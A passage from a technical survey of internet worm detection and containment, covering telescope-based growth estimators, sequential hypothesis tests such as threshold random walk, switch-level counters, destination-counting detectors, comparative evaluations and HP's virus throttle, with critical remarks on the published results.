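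Long intervals also bias the estimate in the epidemic and exponential models. These models multiply the infected population by 1 + β in each interval, but a worm that grows continuously multiplies it by e^β. Slammer's β is 0.093 per second and its infected population grows by 9.8% in one second, so the error is small. Over five seconds, β is 0.47 but the population grows by 59%. When Zou and colleagues tried five-second intervals, the estimate was clearly too high. The logarithmic model avoids this bias because ln I rises by exactly β in each interval, but it still needs enough intervals to fit a line.

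Because nobody knows a new worm's speed in advance, Zou and colleagues suggest recording the time of every scan and running several filters in parallel, each with a different interval. They didn't test this.

A method from Bell Labs avoids the choice by working with the arrival times themselves. Bu, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Design and Evaluation of a Fast and Robust Worm Detection Algorithm*, a patent application, argue that a detector with the wrong interval can miss the growth trend altogether. Their first stage keeps a running total of how much shorter than usual the gaps between unsolicited packets are. The total cannot fall below zero, so it stays low in normal traffic and climbs when the gaps remain short. Once it passes a threshold, a second stage fits the arrivals of new scanning machines to the rate

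b + a × e^(βt)

where b is the background and a sets the initial size of the worm's contribution. The alarm goes off only if β exceeds a small tolerable value with high statistical confidence. This is the explicit test that Zou and colleagues leave to the eye.

### Estimating the vulnerable population

An early estimate of β also shows how large the outbreak could become. Since β = rN/2^32,

N = β × 2^32 / r

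The filter estimates β, and monitors at the exits of local networks measure the scan rate r. With both values, defenders could roughly estimate the eventual number of victims when only about a thousand machines are infected.

The epidemic model can also be used to estimate N, because N appears in its equation. But N affects only the saturation term, which reduces growth by just 0.3% when 0.3% of the machines are infected, and noise in the counts hides an effect that small. In the simulations, the formula was much more accurate.

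Any percentage error in β produces the same percentage error in N, and errors in r matter just as much. If an operator set r to the 11 packets a second that CAIDA observed for Code Red, the estimate of N would be 195,000 instead of 360,000. For worms like Slammer, whose scan rate depends on each machine's bandwidth, the monitored networks may not give a representative average. Zou and colleagues advise caution with the formula in such cases.

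### Worms that scan in sequence

Zou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated worm that scanned addresses in order. The worm chose its starting points like Blaster but had Code Red's scan rate and vulnerable population. They compared two telescopes of 2^20 addresses each, both spread evenly across the internet. One had 16 blocks of 65,536 addresses, and the other had 1,024 blocks of 1,024. During the outbreak, the telescope with 16 blocks recorded less than 0.1% of the infected machines, and the one with 1,024 blocks recorded less than 4%.

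Both telescopes receive the same number of scans on average, but in very different patterns. When 1.3% of the vulnerable machines are infected, only about one of them is scanning each telescope at a time. A machine takes three hours to scan one of the large blocks, so for hours the count depends on whether one or two machines are there. A small block takes less than three minutes, so different machines keep passing through. This makes the count jump from minute to minute, but an analyst can recover the trend by averaging over time.

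Zou and colleagues smoothed the counts by giving each new count a weight of 10% and the previous average 90%. With the 1,024 small blocks, the estimate of β had settled by minute 240, when the worm had infected 1.3% of its potential victims. The 16 large blocks gave equally good data in some runs but worse data in many others.

### False triggers and polluted sensors

Chance alone would almost never activate the filter in these simulations, because the count has to be more than 3.7 standard deviations above the average background three times in a row. Real surges are more of a problem because they can easily last longer than three minutes. Zou and colleagues reply that the filter is meant to reject them, since a surge that jumps to a new level and stays there has a growth rate near zero. They also suggest an extra rule for floods of traffic intended to overload a server, which have one or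 a few targets, while a worm has no particular target.

This reply assumes that only worms produce exponential growth. Even if that is true, the alarm may come too early to tell exponential growth from other kinds. Between minutes 128 and 157 of the Code Red run, a linear increase with the same start and end would differ from the exponential curve by at most about 10%, which is half the random error in a single count. A scanning campaign that gradually added machines could therefore look like a worm for the first half hour. Every published simulation contains a worm, so the results measure how early the alarm comes but not how often it would be false.

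Someone could also fake the growth. *Detecting Internet Worms at Early Stage* (Chen and Ranka, 2005) points out that one machine can send scans with forged source addresses and increase the number of addresses exponentially. Every growth-based detector would then report a worm.

The solution is to check that each source is real. When an outside machine tries to connect to a closed port, the network's gateway replies as if the port were open and includes a number computed with a secret key. To complete the handshake, the machine must return a value based on that number, so it must be able to receive traffic at the source address it used. The gateway counts the source only after this step. In one simulation, the system issued its warning nearly five hours after the worm's release, when the worm had infected 639 machines. The check depends on TCP's handshake, so it wouldn't work for a UDP worm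 such as Slammer. An attacker who controls thousands of real machines could also still fake a convincing outbreak.

### Noise and growth that don't fit the model

Kalman filters work best when errors follow a normal distribution. In *Network Worm Detection using Markov's and Cantelli's Inequalities*, Mowbray (2009) calls typical worm measurements "a very bad fit" for this assumption, because they are whole numbers and the lowest values are the most common. She proposes a threshold based on two inequalities that hold for any non-negative quantity with a finite mean and variance. On 12 days of sampled traffic from a company network, her threshold produced less than a quarter as many false alarms as a method that assumed a normal distribution.

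Much of that improvement probably comes from a higher threshold. Her default threshold is usually about ten standard deviations above the mean, while the other method's is less than five. Her objection is also weaker for telescopes than for the measurements she used, such as the number of addresses one machine contacts in a minute. A telescope adds up scans from many machines, and a count that averages 30 is close to normally distributed if the scans are independent. The objection would be serious for a single /16 with Goldsmith's background of about two scans a minute.

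The assumption of exponential growth is harder to defend. The first version of Code Red grew roughly linearly, so its percentage growth would have fallen steadily and the filter might have treated it as noise. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their models may also fail for worms that exploit several flaws or find victims through existing links between machines.

Even a worm that scans at random spreads irregularly at first. *Toward early warning against Internet worms based on critical-sized networks* (Magkos, Avlonitis and colleagues, 2012) models this by letting the infection rate fluctuate randomly around its average, then calculates how large a monitored network must be for steady growth to outweigh the fluctuations. The required size is proportional to the variance of the fluctuations divided by the square of the average infection rate. With the same fluctuations, a worm that spreads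 half as fast requires a network four times as large.

### Counting new sources instead

*An Effective Architecture and Algorithm for Detecting Worms with Various Scan Techniques* (Wu, Vangala and colleagues, 2004) uses a simpler signal, the number of new machines that scan unused addresses. An aggressive scanner can send thousands of packets but counts only once. To exclude stray packets, the method counts a source only after its second scan. The alarm goes off when, for ten readings in a row, the number of new sources is more than three times the standard deviation over the previous 200 minutes.

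The test added a simulated worm to a day of real web traffic from June 2001 at the University of Auckland, which has a /16 network. The worm had 500,000 vulnerable machines to infect and a scan rate of two per second, and it was released at 03:00. The alarm came at 13:48, when less than 2% of those machines were infected. When the worm scanned only the quarter or so of the address space that was in use, it spread faster and the alarm came at 06:05, with less than 1.1% infected.

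Two per cent of 500,000 is 10,000 machines, about nine times as many as in the Code Red simulation by Zou and colleagues. But the telescope was a sixteenth of the size, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. Counting sources has a different weakness, because the alarm responds to a burst of new sources without checking whether their number is growing exponentially. Wu and colleagues found that floods from many machines caused more false alarms. Xia, Vangala and colleagues (2006) later reported that a combination of several indicators could distinguish worms from such floods and from harmless scans.

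An operator can also use the source list as input for the Kalman filter. After correction for machines that had not yet hit the telescope, the list gave a smoother estimate of β than the scan counts did in the 2003 Code Red simulation.

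## Spotting an infected machine by its connections

The growth trend reveals a worm only after it has infected about a thousand machines, and the warning doesn't identify which machines on the local network an operator should disconnect. A monitor at the network's exit can find the infected machines much sooner, because every scan they send outside the network passes it.

An infected machine usually contacts many different addresses in a short time, and most of these contacts fail because no machine at those addresses runs the service that the worm attacks. The worm also spreads through the same port it arrived on, so a machine infected through port 80 soon starts contacting port 80 on other machines.

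The simplest detectors count the addresses each machine contacts. The Network Security Monitor, an early intrusion detection program, flagged any source that contacted more than 15 addresses within a fixed time. Snort, a later program, had a default limit of 5 addresses in 60 seconds. A worm can stay under such a limit by scanning more slowly, and busy legitimate programs can exceed it. Scanning slowly helps a worm less against a detector that measures the share of contacts that fail.

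### The threshold random walk

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) described the best-known detector of this kind in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*. They studied one-day connection logs from two research institutes in Berkeley. One had about 6,000 machines spread over 131,836 addresses, and the other had about 200 machines on 512 addresses. Apart from sources already known to be hostile, most outside machines that contacted these networks either reached a working service every time or failed every time.

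The detector uses sequential hypothesis testing, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald set out in a 1947 book. It treats each contact with a new address as an independent trial that either succeeds or fails. A normal machine succeeds with probability θ0 and a scanner with a lower probability θ1. Repeat contacts with the same address don't count, so a program that keeps retrying one dead server collects only a single failure. After each trial, the detector updates the likelihood ratio

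Λ = P(outcomes so far | scanner) / P(outcomes so far | normal)

The ratio Λ starts at 1. A success multiplies it by θ1/θ0, which is less than 1, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0), which is more than 1. On a logarithmic scale, Λ moves up and down in steps, hence the name threshold random walk (TRW). The test continues until Λ either reaches an upper threshold η1, when the detector classifies the machine as a scanner, or falls to a lower threshold η0, when it classifies the machine as normal.

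The operator chooses the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm, α, and the lowest acceptable probability of detecting a scanner, β. Wald's approximations then give the thresholds:

η1 = β/α and η0 = (1 − β)/(1 − α)

The upper threshold limits false alarms because a scanner is at least η1 times as likely as a normal machine to produce any sequence of outcomes that reaches it. The chance of flagging a normal machine is therefore at most 1/η1 for any θ0 and θ1 that describe the traffic correctly.

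Jung and colleagues set θ0 to 0.8, θ1 to 0.2, α to 0.01 and β to 0.99. Each failure then multiplies Λ by 0.8/0.2 = 4, each success divides it by 4, and the thresholds are 99 and 1/99. Three straight failures bring Λ to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256, past the upper threshold. A success cancels one failure, so the test flags a machine as soon as its failures outnumber its successes by four. Because Λ jumps from 64 to 256, well past 99, the test would flag only 1 in 257 normal machines if they fitted the model, compared with the limit of 1 in 100 set by α.

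Wald's formula predicts that the test will need 5.4 contacts on average to catch a scanner. An exact calculation, which includes the overshoot past the threshold, gives 6.6. In the logs, the average was mostly between 4 and 4.5, because real scanners failed nearly every time instead of the 80% of the time assumed in the calculations. The test would be slower on a network where scanners often found a working service. At a success rate of 40%, the formula gives 11.8 contacts.

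The next table compares the results of TRW, Snort and Bro at the larger institute. Bro is the intrusion detection program that both institutes ran. It flagged a source that had tried to contact 20 different addresses, but for common services such as web and mail it counted only failed attempts.

| Detector | Average addresses contacted before detection | Share of scanners found | Share of alarms that were correct |
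|---|---|---|---|
| TRW | 4.1 | 96% | 96% |
| Bro | 21.4 | 15% | 100% |
| Snort | 14.1 | 13% | 62% |

The last two columns are less informative than they look. Nobody had an independent record of which machines were scanners, so Jung and colleagues counted a machine as a suspected scanner if at least 80% of its contacts had failed, which is almost what their test measures. They admit that this argument is "nearly circular". This rule identified 692 of the 813 scanners in the comparison, and Bro's alarms identified the other 121. The gain in speed is more convincing, because TRW caught all 121 of the scanners identified by Bro after they had tried an average of four addresses.

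### Testing machines inside the network

Jung and colleagues used their test to look for outside machines scanning a site. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) made two changes to the test so it could find infected machines inside a network that were scanning outwards.

A machine inside the network may have worked normally for days before a worm infects it. The original test stopped watching a machine once it had classified it as normal. Restarting the test would help, but a few recent successes could still delay the alarm. Schechter and colleagues therefore ran the test backwards, starting from the latest contact, so that it reached a verdict on the failures since the infection before it came to the earlier successes. They proved that the following update gives the same alarms without storing the history:

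new Λ = max(1, old Λ × factor for the latest outcome)

Since Λ can't fall below 1, a machine never builds up a good record that could later hide a worm.

This in effect starts a new test at every first contact, so the false alarm rate per test has to be very low. Schechter and colleagues set α to 0.00005 and β to 0.99, which puts the upper threshold at 19,800. They assumed success rates of 0.7 for normal machines and 0.1 for scanners, so a failure multiplies Λ by 3 and a success divides it by 7. Nine straight failures give 19,683, just short of the threshold, so it takes ten to flag a machine.

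It also has to wait for the failures. A site can keep a list of its own working addresses, but not of everyone else's, and most failed connections simply get no answer. In the experiments, a contact counted as failed after three seconds. At 4,000 scans a second, Slammer's average, an infected machine would send 12,000 scans in that time. Schechter and colleagues therefore added a limit that treats every new contact as a failure until a reply arrives:

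- Each machine starts with 10 credits.
- A first contact costs one credit, and a successful one earns two.
- A machine without credits can't make first contacts. After four seconds it receives one credit, so a network outage doesn't lock it out permanently.
- Every second, a balance above 10 shrinks by a third, but not below 10.

If a machine succeeds with probability θ, each contact changes its balance by an average of 2θ − 1 credits. When θ is above one half, the machine gains credits on average and can contact new addresses quickly. At r successful first contacts a second, its balance settles at about 2r, if r is high enough to keep the balance well above 10. Without the shrinking rule, a search engine's monthly crawl could build up hundreds of credits, which a worm that infected the machine could then use. A random scanner uses up its 10 credits at once and has to wait. Three seconds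 later, the test has registered ten failures and raises the alarm.

Schechter and colleagues tested this combination on two traffic records from an internet provider, covering 404 active machines in April 2003 and 451 in January 2004. They compared it with the virus throttle, described in the next section, which delays connections to machines not recently contacted.

| Both records together | Sequential test with credits | Virus throttle |
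|---|---|---|
| Infected machines found, out of 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Alarms for peer-to-peer programs | 17 | 5 |
| Other false alarms | 6 | 0 |
| Machines slowed unnecessarily | 0 | 143 |
| First contacts allowed to two Code Red II infections | 10 and 10 | 6 and 7 |
| First contacts allowed to two slower web scanners | 10 and 10 | 102 and 526 |

The throttle was quicker against Code Red II because it reacts to speed, but for the same reason it takes longer to catch worms that scan slowly. The 12 infected machines are only those that at least one of the two methods found, so the true detection rates may be lower. The count of 143 machines favors the throttle because it leaves out machines with five or fewer connections waiting.

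### A counter for network hardware

*Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) argued for building detection into network switches, because a worm can switch off defences on the machine it infects. Speed and memory are the main constraints in a switch. In the time a gigabit link takes to transmit its smallest packet, a device can access ordinary memory only eight times, or four times per packet if it monitors both directions. An exact list of which machines have contacted each other would also take too much memory.

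Weaver and colleagues reduced the test to one counter per machine. Each new contact adds 1 and a reply subtracts 2, so a success lowers the counter by 1 overall. As in the original test with 0.8 and 0.2, a success cancels a failure. The device blocks new connections from a machine whose counter reaches a threshold, and they suggest 5 for machines outside the network and 10 for machines inside it. The counter stops at −20, so an inside machine that was at that minimum when it was infected could make 30 failed contacts before the device blocked it.

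The whole design needs 5 megabytes of memory. To save space, different connections can share an entry in the connection table, which sometimes makes a failed connection look successful. In the test, the table was about 20% full, and the device would have missed about 20% of individual scans. Weaver and colleagues accepted this because a missed scan usually only delays detection, whereas mistaking a successful connection for a failed one could block an uninfected machine.

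The device also forgives one failure a minute, so a worm that scans more slowly than that can continue indefinitely. They illustrate the importance of a low limit with 256 vulnerable machines on a network of 65,536 addresses, and a worm that aims half its scans at that network. On average, one scan in 512 finds a victim. If the detector tolerates one scan a second, as the virus throttle does, an infected machine finds a new victim every 8.5 minutes. At one scan a minute, it takes 8.5 hours. (Weaver and colleagues call these doubling times, but the doubling times would be 5.9 minutes and 5.9 hours.)

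In a 72-minute record of traffic on the larger Berkeley institute's internet connection, six of its roughly 6,000 machines reached a count above 5 and three reached 10, all through harmless activity. Weaver and colleagues had no data on traffic within an organisation, where they wanted to install the device and where machines may behave differently.

### Counting different destinations

Detectors that count destinations don't need to observe replies. *SWorD*, by Dunlop, Gates and colleagues, keeps a list of the last w SYN packets that left the network and counts the different destination addresses in it. If an unusually high share of the packets went to different addresses, it checks the sender of the newest packet. It flags that sender if the sender alone accounts for more than a set share of the addresses.

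The test used 15 days of traffic from a university network with 1,200 machines, recorded in August 2003, when the Blaster worm arrived. To trigger an alarm, a machine had to contact at least 20 different addresses within a 100-packet window, or about 60 when the window was 2,000 packets. The short window caught about 78% of infected machines within six seconds, and the long one took 20 seconds to catch a similar share. But short windows are more sensitive to ordinary bursts of activity. Before the outbreak, the 100-packet window wrongly flagged an average of 0.044% of healthy machines a day, while windows of 1,000 and 2,000 packets flagged none.

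These rates may be too favourable, because Dunlop and colleagues chose the thresholds using traffic from the same network. They also exempted a mail server and allowed for repeat visits to websites. Since the window holds a fixed number of packets, it covers less time when the network is busy. Before the outbreak, the network sent about five SYN packets a second, so 100 packets covered about 20 seconds. A worm scanning once a minute would never send a fifth of the packets in such a window. Dunlop and colleagues intended the method only for fast worms.

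A window can also cover a fixed time, as in SWORD, a separate system with almost the same name. Stafford, Li and Ehrenkranz, in *On the Performance of SWORD in Detecting Zero-Day-Worm-Infected Hosts*, explain that a longer window lets the operator set a lower per-minute threshold, because short bursts of normal traffic average out. This helps catch slow worms, but the total count needed for an alarm rises, so detection takes longer. For TCP, they settled on 55 suspicious connections in two minutes.

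### Six detectors on the same traffic

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own method on their own data. In *Behavior-based Worm Detectors Compared*, Stafford and Li ran six detectors on the same four traffic records. The records came from a research laboratory, a university campus, a computer science department and a university's wireless network. Each covered about 90 to 310 active machines.

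Stafford and Li added simulated worms that scanned at rates from ten addresses a second to one every 200 seconds. Some worms scanned random addresses, some aimed half their scans at the local network, and some started with a list of working addresses. They ran each combination 16 times, with a different first victim each time, for up to an hour. To compare the detectors' sensitivity fairly, they adjusted each one to produce two false alarms in the hour without a worm. At that rate, a small network would have 48 false alarms a day, and a setting that produced fewer would also catch fewer worms.

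The table gives the average number of random scans that left the network before an alarm, counting only cases in which the detector caught the worm in all 16 runs. "TRW" here is the version by Schechter and colleagues.

| Detector | What it measures | Scans before detection |
|---|---|---|
| TRW | Share of first contacts that fail | About 5 in the laboratory, 50 on the wireless network |
| DSC | Outgoing connections on the same port as a recent incoming one | At most 23 |
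| MRW | New destinations in several time windows | Several hundred on the wireless network, far fewer elsewhere |
| RBS | Time between contacts with new destinations | Several hundred on the wireless network, far fewer elsewhere |
| TRWRBS | Failures and time between contacts | More for slow worms than for fast ones |
| PGD | Number of machines using a protocol and how they connect | 30 to 40 in most networks, over 1,000 on the wireless network in some cases |

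TRW was the most reliable against random scanning. It caught every worm on all four networks at rates as low as one scan every 20 seconds. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) proposed RBS for worms that spread quickly. RBS was dependable only above five scans a second. On the wireless network, MRW missed worms that made fewer than five scans a second.

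DSC raised the alarm after the fewest scans, but outside the laboratory it could catch only much faster worms. The simulations also favored DSC because every outbreak began with an incoming worm connection that it could match. An infected laptop carried into the building would start an outbreak without one.

When worms aimed half their scans at local addresses, most detectors became slightly less sensitive because the local scans never passed the monitor. PGD improved because it looks for several infected machines at once. TRW failed against worms with a long enough list of working addresses, because their connections succeeded, but detectors that ignore connection failures performed as well as before.

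Li, Sisodia and Stafford repeated the comparison in *On the Detection of Smart, Self-Propagating Internet Worms*, using traffic from Mirai, a worm that infected over 300,000 cameras and other small devices in 2016. Their traffic record came from an exchange point, where networks connect to each other, and they gave the detectors only the incoming traffic. This ruled out TRW, TRWRBS and DSC, which need traffic in both directions. Their own detector, a redesigned SWORD, outperformed the remaining three and flagged some sources that sent as few as five scans. Because the group was testing its own detector, an independent test would be useful.

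### Legitimate programs that look like scanners

The number of false alarms varied greatly between networks. With its published settings, MRW had at least one false alarm active during every minute on the department network and none on the campus network. TRWRBS wrongly flagged five machines on the wireless network and none on the campus or department networks. Stafford and Li traced many of the false alarms on the wireless network to the games Counter-Strike and Neverwinter Nights and to the file-sharing program BitTorrent, which was active on 33 machines.

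Peer-to-peer programs are the most common problem in these studies. They contact many other users' machines, which are often offline or refuse the connection. They caused half of the 34 alarms in the test by Schechter and colleagues and most of the false alarms in SWorD.

Web crawlers and proxies caused 29 of the 33 false alarms that TRW raised at the larger Berkeley institute. A crawler follows outdated links to servers that no longer exist. A proxy forwards requests for many users, so a few infected users can make the proxy look infected. Mail servers resemble scanners when they retry messages to unreachable servers. The harmless traffic that Weaver and colleagues found included Windows file sharing, printer monitoring and a client with faulty name-server settings.

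Some false alarms arise because the sequential test wrongly assumes that failures are independent. If a normal machine failed 30% of the time at random, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about six in a million. But when a remote network went down in January 2004, contacts with several of its servers failed together, and three people's web browsing apparently set off the alarm. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point to a related difficulty on networks where machines and services come and go.

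Operators can exempt known mail servers, but a worm on an exempt server could then scan freely. They can also give some contacts less weight, and Weaver and colleagues suggest counting a printer-monitoring request as a quarter of a failure. Operators can also set separate thresholds for different groups of machines. Li and Stafford, in *Detecting Smart, Self-Propagating Internet Worms*, group machines automatically by the number of destinations they contact during a training period. A desktop computer that starts to behave like a mail server then triggers an alarm, but a real mail server doesn't.

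## The virus throttle: delaying connections to new machines

A detector must gather evidence before anyone can respond, and a fast worm can send thousands of scans in the meantime. Another approach is to limit every machine's connections all the time, infected or not. Matthew Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) proposed a limit of this kind that ordinary users should hardly notice.

Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol, based his virus throttle on a difference between how infected and normal machines connect to others. An infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A normal machine makes fewer connections, mostly to machines it has contacted recently, such as its usual mail server. HP's measurements suggested that normal machines seldom contact more than one new machine a second. The throttle therefore delays only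 connections to machines not recently contacted.

### The algorithm

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes the version that HP tested. The throttle intercepts every SYN just before the machine sends it and compares the destination with the working set, a list of up to five recently contacted addresses.

1. If the address is in the working set, the SYN goes out immediately.
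2. If the address is not in the set but the set has a free place, the SYN goes out immediately and the address joins the set.
3. Otherwise, the SYN joins a delay queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle sends the SYN at the head of the queue, together with any others waiting for the same address. That address replaces the oldest one in the working set. If no SYN is waiting and the set is full, the throttle just removes the oldest address.
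5. If the queue reaches 100 packets, the throttle blocks all further connections from the machine.

In this example, the machine has already contacted A, B, C, D and E, in that order.

| Time | Event | Working set afterwards | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Request to E, sent at once | A B C D E | empty |
| 0.2 s | Request to F, delayed | A B C D E | F |
| 0.3 s | Request to G, delayed | A B C D E | F G |
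| 0.4 s | Second request to F, delayed | A B C D E | F G F |
| 1.0 s | Both requests to F sent | B C D E F | G |
| 1.5 s | Request to A, delayed | B C D E F | G A |
| 2.0 s | Request to G sent | C D E F G | A |
| 3.0 s | Request to A sent | D E F G A | empty |
| 4.0 s | No request waiting, oldest address removed | E F G A | empty |
| 4.2 s | Request to H, sent at once | E F G A H | empty |

The request to G waits longest, at 1.7 seconds. The request to A also waits, because A left the set half a second earlier. A worm that scans 100 random addresses a second would make the queue grow by 99 packets each second.

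HP chose the settings by replaying recorded traffic through a simulated throttle. A larger working set or a faster release delays fewer legitimate connections but also lets more scans through. A working set of five addresses and one release per second worked well for web traffic. Email needed a larger working set and a much slower release. The UDP version counts every outgoing packet as a connection attempt, because UDP has no SYN.

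The same idea can work against worms that don't scan, such as instant-messaging worms, which send themselves to everyone on a user's contact list. Williamson points out in *IM security* that the users with the longest lists, who would otherwise spread the worm furthest, are also the most likely to trigger the throttle.

### Why delay is safer than refusal

The throttle delays connections without identifying which ones belong to a worm, so it holds up some legitimate ones. Refusing those connections would make programs fail, but users often don't notice a short delay. HP could therefore set a much stricter limit than users would otherwise have tolerated.

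A long queue is also evidence of infection. Twycross and Williamson observed that the queue rarely held more than a handful of packets on normal machines, so they treated a queue of 100 as an almost certain sign that something was wrong.

At that point the throttle refuses connections, even to addresses in the working set, so an error now disconnects a legitimate user or server. The HP team's article in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin (2003) mentions a milder option, suspending only the program making the connections. In either case the throttle can alert a person. Williamson told ITBusiness.ca that he wanted to contain problems automatically but leave the final decisions to people, because nobody wants an anti-virus system to turn off the payroll system.

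### How quickly the throttle stops a worm

Twycross and Williamson infected one machine with Nimda, a Windows worm from 2001, and measured how long the throttle took to block it. They also wrote a harmless test worm whose scan rate they could set. It could "infect" only machines where they had already installed it.

If a worm scans r new addresses a second and the throttle releases one, the queue grows by r − 1 packets a second and should reach 100 packets after 100/(r − 1) seconds. The next table compares this prediction with the measurements. The rows for 2, 5 and 10 scans a second come from Virus Bulletin.

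| Worm | Scans per second | Predicted time to block | Measured time | Scans let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 2 | 100 s | 106.1 s | 104 |
| Test worm | 5 | 25 s | 26.5 s | 25 |
| Test worm | 10 | 11.1 s | 11.2 s | 11 |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.26 s | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.56 s | 2.34 s | 2 |
| Test worm | 60 | 1.69 s | 1.37 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 80 | 1.27 s | 1.04 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 100 | 1.01 s | 0.91 s | 1 |
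| Test worm | 150 | 0.67 s | 0.21 s | 0 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.50 s | 0.02 s | 0 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.84 s | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.12 s | 0.02 s | 0 |

The predicted time is accurate to about 6% for rates up to 20 scans a second and somewhat too long between 40 and 100. Above 100, the prediction is badly wrong. At 200 scans a second, the queue filled 25 times faster than predicted, as if the worm had been sending 5,000 scans a second.

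Twycross and Williamson don't explain the discrepancy. The fast worms may have sent their scans in bursts, and the first burst could have filled the queue well before the first second ended. The fastest times would then depend more on how a worm spaces its scans than on its average rate.

Nimda's scan rate is also uncertain. The paper gives 120 scans a second in its table of results but "around 200" in the text, and the Virus Bulletin article gives 300 to 400. At 400 scans a second, the formula predicts 0.25 seconds, which matches the measured time, so the highest figure may be right.

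### Nimda on sixteen machines

Twycross and Williamson then put 16 vulnerable Windows machines on one network, infected one of them with Nimda and recorded how the worm spread. They varied the number of machines with throttles and averaged ten runs for each setting.

| Machines with throttles | Infections | Worm traffic compared with no throttles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | All 16 in just over 20 minutes | 100% |
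| 25% | Almost as without throttles | About 75% |
| 50% | Almost as without throttles | Less than half |
| 75% | About half the machines in 20 minutes, and not all 16 after 70 minutes | About 10% |
| 100% | No spread | Soon zero |

The paper reports that the time to infect all the machines was "slightly reduced" when 25% or 50% of them had throttles. Taken literally, this means that the throttles helped the worm, but it is probably noise or a wording error. Virus Bulletin says that the throttles slowed the worm only when more than half of the machines had them.

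The two accounts also differ on the 75% setting. According to Virus Bulletin, Nimda did infect all 16 machines, in about an hour, and traffic would be about a quarter of the normal level. Its traffic figure looks like an estimate based on the four machines without throttles, whereas the paper's 10% comes from recorded traffic.

Throttles reduced traffic much more than they reduced infections because a throttled machine can still be infected. Once infected, it stops scanning almost immediately, but a single unthrottled machine can keep infecting others for as long as it runs. Nimda also preferred targets on its own local network, which made this a hard test. Reducing traffic is useful in itself, since Nimda's connection requests had overwhelmed routers and firewalls.

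Neither account says whether the first infected machine had a throttle. In the 75% runs it usually can't have had one, because otherwise the worm would have stopped at the first machine in most runs, and the average share of machines infected could not have reached half. An outbreak that began on a random machine would therefore have done less damage than these results suggest.

The experiment also favoured the throttle, because Nimda could not have switched it off. Windows ran in a virtual machine on top of Linux, and the throttle was part of Linux. The HP team knew that a worm could disable the throttle on an ordinary machine. The Bugbear worm was already disabling firewalls and anti-virus software, and the team suggested hiding the throttle or moving it into the network.

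### What a ceiling does without the block

Suppose that every machine on the internet had a ceiling of one new contact a second, but that nobody ever disconnected an infected machine. The scan rate r would fall to 1 a second, and the growth rate β would be N/2^32 a second. For Code Red, with N = 360,000, the doubling time would be

ln 2 × 2^32/360,000 ≈ 8,300 seconds, or 2.3 hours

The next table gives the results for both worms, including how long the logistic equation predicts each would take to spread from one machine to half of the vulnerable population.

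| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable machines, N | 360,000 | 75,000 |
| Normal scan rate per second | 6 | 4,000 |
| Normal doubling time | 23 min | 10 s |
| Doubling time with the ceiling | 2.3 h | 11 h |
| Normal time to infect half | 7 h | 2 min 40 s |
| Time to infect half with the ceiling | 42 h | 7.4 days |

The ceiling slows Code Red by a factor of six and Slammer by a factor of 4,000. Slammer becomes the slower of the two because, under the ceiling, a worm's growth rate depends only on the number of vulnerable machines, and Slammer had fewer. Administrators would have a week to respond to Slammer, which had finished spreading before anyone could react when there was no ceiling.

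But growth would still be exponential, and both worms would eventually infect every vulnerable machine unless administrators cleaned the infected ones. To bring the reproduction number R below 1, they would have to clean each machine within 3.3 hours of infection on average for Code Red, or 16 hours for Slammer. In late July 2001, the patched share of Code Red's victims was rising by only 1.5% a day.

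At six scans a second, Code Red would fill the queue in 20 seconds, and the throttle would then block the machine. By that point, about 20 scans would have left it. Each scan has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of finding a victim, so an infected machine would infect an average of 0.002 others before it was blocked. If every machine had a throttle, the outbreak would almost certainly die out at once.

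A worm that contacts no more than one new address a second never builds up a queue, so only the ceiling limits it. If it scans the whole internet at random, the doubling times in the table apply. On a network with many vulnerable machines it would spread far faster, as in the local example from Weaver and colleagues.

### The cost to normal users

Web browsing produces the kind of burst that the throttle delays. Jung and colleagues (2008) note that a browser opens several connections at once to fetch the objects embedded in a page, while a program that logs into a remote server may need only one. If the objects are all on one server, the throttle can delay only the first contact. But if they are spread across 20 servers that the machine hasn't recently contacted, the connection to the last one may be delayed by about 20 seconds. A limit that suits the login program can therefore be too strict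 for a browser on the same machine.

HP's published trials were small. The most detailed one throttled all TCP connections for three users over two months.

| Delay | Connections |
|---|---|
| None | 80,641 |
| 1 second | 1,428 |
| 2 seconds | 300 |
| 3 seconds | 29 |
| 4 seconds | 2 |
| 5 seconds | 1 |

About 98% of the connections went through without delay, the queue never held more than five packets, and, anecdotally, the users noticed nothing. But use was light, at roughly 450 connections per person per day. Twycross and Williamson were also running a larger trial on a shared gateway, and they replayed traffic they had recorded on an 80-port switch. They reported no noticeable slowdown on the gateway and no false alarms in the recorded traffic, but called these results preliminary and gave few numbers.

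This kind of throttle is unsuitable for machines that contact many different machines at high rates. Virus Bulletin lists web crawlers, network scanners, notification services and, for UDP, name servers. Microsoft's naming service and part of its file-sharing system also sent bursts of UDP packets to many machines.

In *Reducing Worm Detection Time and False Alarm in Virus Throttling* (2005), Kim, Shim and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by changing how the throttle measures the queue. HP's throttle counts a repeated SYN as a new attempt, so a program that keeps retrying a waiting address can lengthen the queue. Their version counts the different destinations waiting instead of the packets, so all retries to one address count as one. It also uses a weighted average of the queue length, so a short burst has less effect. Averaging alone would normally delay an alarm, but they say their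 method also shortens detection time. One way to do this would be to lower the threshold, since normal traffic involves fewer destinations than packets.

A throttle can also base its limit on something other than the connection rate. Wong, Bielski and colleagues (2005) compared several rate limiters on recorded normal and attack traffic from a large network. Limits based on DNS, the system that translates names into addresses, made substantially fewer errors than the others. Ordinary programs usually look up a machine's name before contacting it, but a random scanner generates the address itself and so needs no lookup.

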